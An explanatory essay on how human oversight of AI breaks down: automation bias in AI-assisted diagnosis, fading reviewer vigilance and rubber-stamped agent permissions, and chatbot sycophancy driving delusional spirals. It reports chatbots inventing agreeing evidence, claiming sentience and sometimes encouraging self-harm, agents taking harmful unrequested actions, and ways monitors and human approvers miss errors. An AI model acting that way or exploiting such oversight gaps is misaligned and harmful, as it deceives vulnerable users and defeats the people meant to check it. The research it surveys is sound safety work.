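Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. A step-by-step explanation leading to a diagnosis helped most, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI, but GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group.

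The formula helps locate the loss. With step-by-step explanations, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases. Radiologists followed over 90% of its right diagnoses and rejected about 70% of its wrong ones. If they had replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the right one, they would have scored about 87%. They scored lower than the model, so they must have found the right diagnosis in fewer than four in ten of the cases it got wrong. In the rest, they either accepted its mistake or made a different one.

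Planting errors in AI advice measures the harm from wrong advice more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because every doctor had access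 to advice, the trial doesn't show whether the doctors with bad advice would have done better with none.

Some results are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses of AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists usually caught these fabrications, and they made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The 6.5% comes from their own reports, so it may not include fabrications they missed. The trial was also not designed to test the model alone, so it supports giving cardiologists the model's advice but doesn't settle whether the two together do better than the model alone.

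The effect of advice also depends on the recipient's experience. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. The doctors who stand to gain most from good advice may also be the least able to recognise bad advice, as the inexperienced mammogram readers were.

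### When the advice gets worse

A person can adjust to an unreliable AI only if they notice that it is unreliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 doctors classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers cut in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

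At the start, the doctors were about nine points less accurate than the AI. At the end, the AI was always wrong, so *a* in the formula was 0 and the joint accuracy was *q*, which means the doctors reached the right answer despite wrong advice about 58% of the time. If they had accepted all the advice, they would always have been wrong. But the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in this last block, which should have made the malfunction easier to spot. Only six of the doctors (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

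Neely gives no score for doctors working without the AI, so the 58% could reflect difficult heart sounds as well as misleading advice. The fault was also far more abrupt than most failures in practice. A gradual decline would presumably be harder to notice, and many doctors wouldn't learn the right answer for weeks, if at all. In addition, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the researchers call their results initial evidence.

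### Remedies for a single decision

Explanations are supposed to let people check the AI's reasoning instead of taking its answer on trust. The evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro et al. (2024) found no significant effect in their review, but Vaccaro et al. (2026) found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers. The 2026 result is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, and the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number.

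The trial by Spitzer and colleagues is better evidence because it assigned explanations at random. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis without an explanation. Part of this may have come from better advice, since the step-by-step prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. It remained in an analysis of all cases that adjusted for the model's correctness.

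Adding text to AI advice does not necessarily improve it. A third group saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, and followed the first one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis without an explanation followed wrong advice in 25% to 31% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop considering other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete. In the study of rare blood diseases, biased answers from the model greatly reduced doctors' gains, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not fix this. Explanations seem most useful when they contain something the reader can check independently, which a fluent justification for a wrong answer may not provide.

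The 2024 review also found no significant effect from showing people the AI's confidence, though this could help them decide which answers to check. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing radiologists an uncertain prediction made them less accurate. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more encouraging result from a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9.

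The rating for each case was the average of ratings from three models of different families, not the model's own confidence, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion on the advice. This would work less well on mistakes that the models share, because the light could be green for a wrong answer. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which of them helped.

Deciding before seeing the advice is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a technique that makes people think for themselves before they can rely on a suggestion. It should reduce overreliance, but it could also make people defend their first answer and reject good advice. In the heart-sound study, the doctors who decided first did no better overall. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong and the technique should have helped most, they scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Neely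 reports no margin of error for this gap, so it is only weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it doesn't support the technique. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read every case without the program and then again with it, and found no sign that the order affected accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions helped doctors more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. Recording a first answer is still useful for measuring reliance, even if it doesn't improve the decision.

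Another option is to divide the cases instead of deciding each one jointly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the program, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who can see the program's prediction. If missing a condition is very harmful, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. The program would handle the cases it predicts with high confidence. The calculation uses the experiment's data for one condition at a time, and nobody has tried the resulting system on new patients. Dividing the work has some support from the 2026 review, which found that it was associated with better results relative to both baselines.

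Whichever remedy a firm chooses, it needs to measure both kinds of reviewer error. Neely recommends planting known errors in the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch, which gives an estimate of *q*. The firm can estimate *p* by including cases where the AI is known to be right and counting how many of those answers the reviewers overturn.

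## Why people miss the errors of a system they supervise

The doctors in those studies had a decision to make in every case. A supervisor usually has one only when the system goes wrong. As the system improves, those occasions become rarer, and people tend to get worse at spotting them. The errors that get past both are

undetected errors = error rate of the system × (1 − share of errors the person catches)

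Suppose an AI agent carries out 10,000 actions a month for a firm, and an employee reviews each one. The agent gets 5% of them wrong and the employee catches 90% of the errors, so 50 of the 500 errors get through, or 0.5% of all actions. The firm then replaces the agent with one that gets only 1% wrong. The employee now sees an error once in a hundred actions instead of once in twenty, and catches only 40% of them, so 60 of the 100 errors get through, or 0.6% of all actions.

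The better agent makes a fifth as many errors, but more errors reach the firm's customers. The employee would have to catch at least half of the better agent's errors to prevent that increase. The employee also now reads 250 actions for every error caught, up from 22. These numbers are invented, and whether attention really falls this far depends on why it falls.

### When errors are rare

A reviewer who checks an action and finds nothing wrong has spent effort for no visible result. After a hundred such checks, a glance seems to work as well as a careful reading, because both nearly always end in approval. A reviewer who misses an error by glancing often doesn't find out, so nothing corrects the habit.

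Tiredness makes this worse within a single session. Between 1948 and 1950 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch for rare signals over long periods. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and then stayed low, as *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts. A break may restore alertness, but it doesn't change the reviewer's expectation that the next action will be fine.

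People also check less for problems themselves when a machine is supposed to alert them. The same article describes a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which an automated aid occasionally failed to report a problem. Participants with the aid missed 41% of those problems, while participants without it missed 3%.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal 2018 crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation accidents, and concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. They are worse at detecting failures when the system rarely fails. This is usually called *automation complacency*.

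A better system lets more errors through overall only if attention falls faster than the error rate, and none of this shows that it does. An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua may come close to showing it. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular book's account of the experiment, in which 181 recruiters each assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI reportedly became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

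### When approval becomes routine

When an AI agent asks for permission, the user's own task has to wait. Approving lets the work continue, while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. Since almost every request is harmless, approving at once is nearly always right. After enough repetitions, people approve the prompt without reading the command in it.

People were approving machine actions out of habit before AI agents existed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, often paused because of minor faults, and its operators pressed the P key several times a day to resume treatment. When software errors produced dangerous doses, the operators pressed P as usual. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, six patients received massive overdoses and three of them died.

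Approving requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seems to have become routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they are willing to refuse when the decision is bigger. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem.

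Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

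The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own code. But low stakes can't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were low throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop may have occurred because the testers who had already been through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

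### When control comes back too late

An overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what it will do next and why that would be wrong in order to step in. Researchers call this *situation awareness*. Bainbridge warned that someone who only watches can lose this awareness, and then has to take over just when something happens that the system can't handle.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an employee was in the driver's seat to monitor it. A little over 19 minutes earlier, the software had disengaged, and the driver had steered for about ten seconds before switching it back on. The driver had nothing more to enter on the car's tablet. Phone records show that the driver was streaming a television show, and video from inside the car shows the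 driver looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
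| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, with no time left to steer around it, and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
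| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds a warning and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian early but could not predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected her steady movement across the road. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

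Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, but it did not alert the driver that the wait had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then hard braking could not prevent it.

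The warning therefore came too late for the driver to take over. After looking up, the driver took about a second to turn the wheel, five times as long as the warning allowed. Only someone already watching the road could have reacted in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact.

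An engineer could reproduce the misclassification by replaying the sensor data with nobody in the car, so it was a machine fault. The delay in braking is closer to the invoice case, because Uber relied on the driver as the main protection in an emergency. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

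The crash is weaker evidence of how attention fades, because the driver was streaming a show for the whole trip rather than gradually losing concentration. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but also a clear case of deliberate distraction. Still, she had completed this route 73 times with the software in control, which may have made watching seem unnecessary. Uber had also removed a second employee from its test cars about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely looked at the videos from the inward-facing cameras.

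AI agents seldom demand a response within a second, but their users can lose track in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues point out that to judge a single request, a user may need to know the agent's plan, what it has already done, which tools it used and what it has written along the way. An agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it and spreads it over many places, so users rely on shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

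Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while its plan is still running. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't adapt. The argument also relies partly on users' reports of losing concentration, which can't show how many errors those users missed.

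### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying people to stay alert gets more expensive as AI improves, which they call the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, when errors are rare, reviewers have to put effort into checking work that is almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply. A rational firm might then delay adopting a better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

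Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version. The AI makes an error with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which the employer can't observe, and catches a share *q*(*e*) of the errors. The final output is then correct with probability

1 − *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*))

Suppose the reviewer catches a share of errors equal to their effort, so that *q*(*e*) = *e*, and that effort costs them *e*²/2 dollars per item in time and tedium. The employer pays *R* dollars for every correct item. A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by *R* × *p* per unit of effort, and raises their cost by *e* per unit. They stop where the two are equal:

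*e* = *R* × *p*

To get the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the employer must pay *R* = 0.5/*p* per correct item, where *p* is the AI's error rate. That is $10 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, $50 at 1%, and $500 at 0.1%. The effort costs the reviewer only 12.5 cents per item. The pay must be this high because, when the AI is 99% accurate, a reviewer who does nothing still collects it on 99% of items.

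Checking only a random sample of the work does not help, because the reviewer's effort still matters only where the AI has made an error. Yin and colleagues prove that more complicated payment rules don't solve the problem either. If pay depends only on the accuracy of the output and rises with it, the payment required grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, although it may grow more slowly than 1/*p*.

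The result depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer $50 for each wrong item, the reviewer would have the same incentive as if paid $50 for each correct one, but the expected fine would be only 25 cents per item at a 1% error rate. Few employees would accept such a contract. The model also leaves out professional pride and fear of dismissal, which may keep people checking without extra pay. It leaves out fatigue too, which extra pay may not fix.

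The paradox matters when one missed error can kill someone or destroy a database. It may not matter much for minor errors, because there is less reason to check for them when few remain.

### Inattention or supervision by exception

Approving an agent's steps without reading them can be a reasonable choice. An experienced user may have learned which steps are safe and decided to let the agent run, stepping in only when something looks wrong. Managers supervise competent staff in much the same way.

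Anthropic's February 2026 report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that Claude Code users relied more on automatic approval as they gained experience. According to figures given by Blockchain News, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had not simply stopped watching.

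The figures are consistent with supervision by exception but don't prove it. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, while a user with automatic approval on can only interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, such as changing their minds about the task. And the people who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually confident from the start.

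*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined how 400 people changed as they repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient about all code.

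Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But a reviewer who reads just as carefully as before and finds fewer mistakes would also approve more and comment less. The study did not directly measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study. The time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes waiting time, so it is a poor measure of how long reviewers spent reading the code.

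Counting missed errors would separate the two explanations better than counting approvals. People who supervise by exception are likely to let trivial mistakes pass but catch about as many serious ones as they did when they were new, and to interrupt before the damage is done. People who have stopped paying attention are likely to miss more of both kinds than they did when they were new. A researcher could test this by planting harmless fake errors, both trivial and serious, at random points in the same users' sessions over several months. The researcher could also record whether users open the changed files or ask for more information when a step is risky. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking this because a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing.

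Anthropic's experiment with the testers is the closest to such a test so far. It counts against supervision by exception, because 86% of the testers approved a planted command that was clearly dangerous. But they had to approve each request, an arrangement that experienced users tend to abandon, and Anthropic did not report how beginners and experienced users compared. The vigilance problem also remains under supervision by exception, because the user still has to notice the rare step that needs stopping.

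### What might help

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often and about more serious matters. Suppose the firm with the better agent adds an automatic filter that forwards only 400 of the 10,000 actions to its employee, including 89 of the 100 errors. More than one in five forwarded actions is now wrong, so careful reading is worthwhile again. If the employee catches 90% of the errors they see, about 20 get through, compared with 60 before, including 11 that the filter never forwarded to the employee.

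Research on other decisions supports dividing cases this way. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people make less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. As in the X-ray study, the best policy left only the uncertain cases to people, and showing them the AI's predictions as well added almost no benefit.

Claude Code's automatic mode works similarly. A classifier allows routine actions and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the product returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so having both check every command would have stopped only six more than the classifier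 alone.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Planted test errors deal with rarity and incentives together. Yin and colleagues propose forcing the AI to make a deliberate error on a small share of items, ρ, and paying a bonus *b* each time the reviewer corrects one. With the same effort costs as before, the reviewer chooses

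*e* = ρ × *b*

With planted errors, the reviewer's incentive to search no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is $10, the reviewer catches half of all errors and earns an expected bonus of 25 cents per item, however good the AI becomes. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they will look only for the planted ones. The employer also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command.

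Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people a break or retraining when they miss a planted error. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use it against staff. People may also learn to do well on such tests without supervising any better, and the tests can contain only errors that somebody thought of in advance.

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either measure. Rotation should help with tiredness, but it will do less to change the expectation that everything is fine, because a new reviewer will soon learn that most of the work is correct. It can also make handovers worse, since the new reviewer knows less about what the system has been doing. A long run of approvals is a good reason to check a reviewer's work, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was careless, because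 a good agent will produce long runs too.

Some approvers read every request and still can't judge it, because they see only the agent's own account. A command that uploads code can look the same whether the destination is private or public. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions, and presenting related changes together so that reviewers see their combined effect. The best evidence that independent information helps comes from a machine reviewer, Claude Code's classifier. After outside testers found attacks that it missed, Anthropic gave it more facts about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public. On a new set of attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of those the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Nobody seems to have tested whether showing people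 the same facts would help them as much.

A 0.2-second warning would have been too short to be useful in any case. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds. It also stopped relying on the driver for the final second. The software no longer delays emergency braking and will brake hard even if it can only soften the impact, and Volvo's own emergency braking stays on.

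## How a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user holds it firmly. The user is often paying very close attention, whereas someone supervising a car or a coding agent can fail by not paying attention.

Suppose an office worker's manager cancels two meetings in a row, and the worker asks a chatbot whether the manager is planning to fire them. The chatbot replies that cancelled meetings can be a warning sign. The worker, now a little surer, mentions a curt email, and the chatbot says the email fits the pattern. By the fifth message, the worker is much surer than at the start, partly because of the chatbot's replies, and when they ask why the manager wants them gone, the chatbot suggests reasons.

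If the worker starts at even odds and takes each agreeing reply as doubling the odds, five replies are enough to make them nearly certain:

odds = 1 × 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or a probability of 32/33 ≈ 97%

Doubling the odds after each reply would be correct if the chatbot were twice as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, and if each reply drew on new evidence. If the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the suspicion was true, its replies are not evidence, and the worker should still consider the suspicion 50% likely.

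### Why good reasoning is not enough

It is tempting to blame the worker for reasoning badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this by simulating a user who updates perfectly on the evidence. The user wants to know one yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

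1. The user states an opinion, picking a side at random in proportion to their belief. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
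4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, taking the report as honest and impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides the odds of the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The user therefore becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once supporting reports outnumber opposing ones by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. For each of 11 values of π, they simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds and counted how often it happened.

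The loop appears in the chance that the next report supports the falsehood. If *b* is the user's current belief in it, that chance is

π × *b* + (1 − π) × 0.4

Suppose the chatbot is sycophantic half the time. An undecided user has a 45% chance of hearing support for the falsehood, so they tend to drift towards the truth. For a user who is already 90% sure of the falsehood, the chance is 65%. The tipping point is 60% confidence in the falsehood, and a few early reports that happen to support it can push a user past that point.

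Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when the chatbot was sycophantic only 10% of the time, and they happened in half of the conversations when it was always sycophantic. A chatbot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than one that invented evidence to agree with the user, so the agreement did harm beyond that of false information.

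Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies, the first of which was to bar the chatbot from stating falsehoods. This reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which truth to report. At least one of the two pieces of evidence favours the falsehood in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of rounds, so a sycophantic chatbot could report such a piece in 64% of rounds, while an impartial one would do so in 40%. With ten pieces to choose from, a sycophantic chatbot could find true evidence for the falsehood in more than 99% of rounds.

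The second remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The warned user estimated how sycophantic it was while also trying to work out the fact. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than at baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the chatbot agreed so often that the user learned to discount it.

Combining the remedies worked less well than only warning users. Warned users spiralled more often with a chatbot that could only tell the truth than with one that could lie, probably because selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery. Warnings have also failed in real cases. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both carried on after coming to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

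The word "ideal" in the paper's title needs qualification. The unwarned user reasons perfectly, but from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial, so the results for the warned user are better evidence that good reasoning is not enough to prevent a spiral. Neither user can ask a friend or check a second source. Both also start out 50% sure of the false claim, while hardly anyone starts out that sure that the universe is false. Chandra and colleagues report that spirals are rarer when users start out more sceptical, but that the pattern is the same.

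They also treat the ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist, which doesn't quite follow. The radiologists who gave a program's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight were reasoning badly, but someone who discounted a sycophantic chatbot's evidence as heavily would be safer than the ideal user.

### Whether people absorb a machine's bias

The simulated user changes its beliefs because the programmers designed it to. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether real people change theirs. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

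The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it labelled 65% of new sets "more sad". It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When individual answers are hard to predict, a classifier can score well by choosing the more common one more often. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it labelled every set "more sad".

A new group of people then did the task with the classifier. On each of 300 trials they gave a first answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. The share of "more sad" first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that set, rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. When another group saw answers from people instead, their first answers did not change significantly.

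The difference arose partly because the classifier was more biased than the people it replaced, who answered "more sad" about 55% of the time. But the label also mattered, because when Glickman and Sharot told participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, the share in the last block reached only 55.3%.

People also misjudged how much a program had influenced them. In a second experiment, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with help from several programs. A biased program increased the bias in participants' own estimates as much as an accurate program improved their accuracy, but participants believed that the accurate program had influenced them more. A user who sincerely says that a chatbot hasn't affected their views may therefore be wrong.

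These experiments cover only half of the loop, because the classifier learned from one group and influenced another, and never adapted to the person using it. They also tested snap judgements about faces, which differ greatly from beliefs about one's own life. In a 2026 study in *Science*, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbot replies can make people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, while increasing their trust in the chatbot and their dependence on it.

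### What the chat logs contain

Researchers can observe the whole loop only in long conversations, which are private. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, supplied by them or their families. Many participants came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists referred others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

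The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings" or "the user endorses a delusion". A language model then applied the codes to every message, using the three previous messages as context. On 560 messages that people also coded, the model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time, though agreement was much lower for some codes.

Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Roughly half of the logs included a pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel, and roughly half included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The chatbots were sycophantic in some way in over 70% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. They often restated the user's idea, extended it and then told the user how important it was. One user who began by writing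 fiction with a chatbot came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

Affection seems to have kept some conversations going. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. This is a correlation, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to say romantic things.

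The chatbots also handled crises inconsistently. Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and one of the 19 users died by suicide. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to 9.9%.

The researchers chose these logs for harm and dropped those without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common spirals are. It also has no comparison group. If chatbots flatter users in 70% of their messages in harmless conversations too, flattery alone doesn't explain why these 19 people spiralled. For this reason, Moore and colleagues warn against using their codes to detect delusional conversations.

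### Who influences whom

A log full of agreement doesn't show whether the agreement affected the user, who might have become just as deluded if the chatbot had said nothing of interest. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the logs of 19 users from the same project to compare these possibilities. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades with every turn. Influence can run along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages.

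A version without the path from chatbot to user fitted the logs significantly worse. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, losing half its strength in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The strongest path was from the chatbot to itself. Its accumulated influence averaged 1.09 on a logarithmic scale, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional message. The chatbot's average influence on the user corresponds to an increase of about 46% in the odds.

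A chatbot might keep a delusion going because, with every new message, the model receives the whole conversation again, including its own earlier replies. If it has already called the user's theory a breakthrough, a plausible continuation treats the theory as one. After agreeing once, the chatbot may therefore keep endorsing the theory even when the user's latest message is neutral.

This is better evidence of a loop than counting agreeable messages, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused anyone's delusions. Something outside the conversation, such as a lack of sleep or the onset of an illness, could drive the user's messages and, through them, the chatbot's. The labels could also be biased, because the language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it. A delusional message could therefore make the next one look more delusional than it was, which would create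 some apparent influence even if there were none.

### How often it happens

Most users never join a support group, so estimates of how often users and chatbots reinforce false beliefs have to come from ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define to include conversations that leave someone with false beliefs about reality.

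A conversation counted as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusional belief. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) met this standard. In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements.

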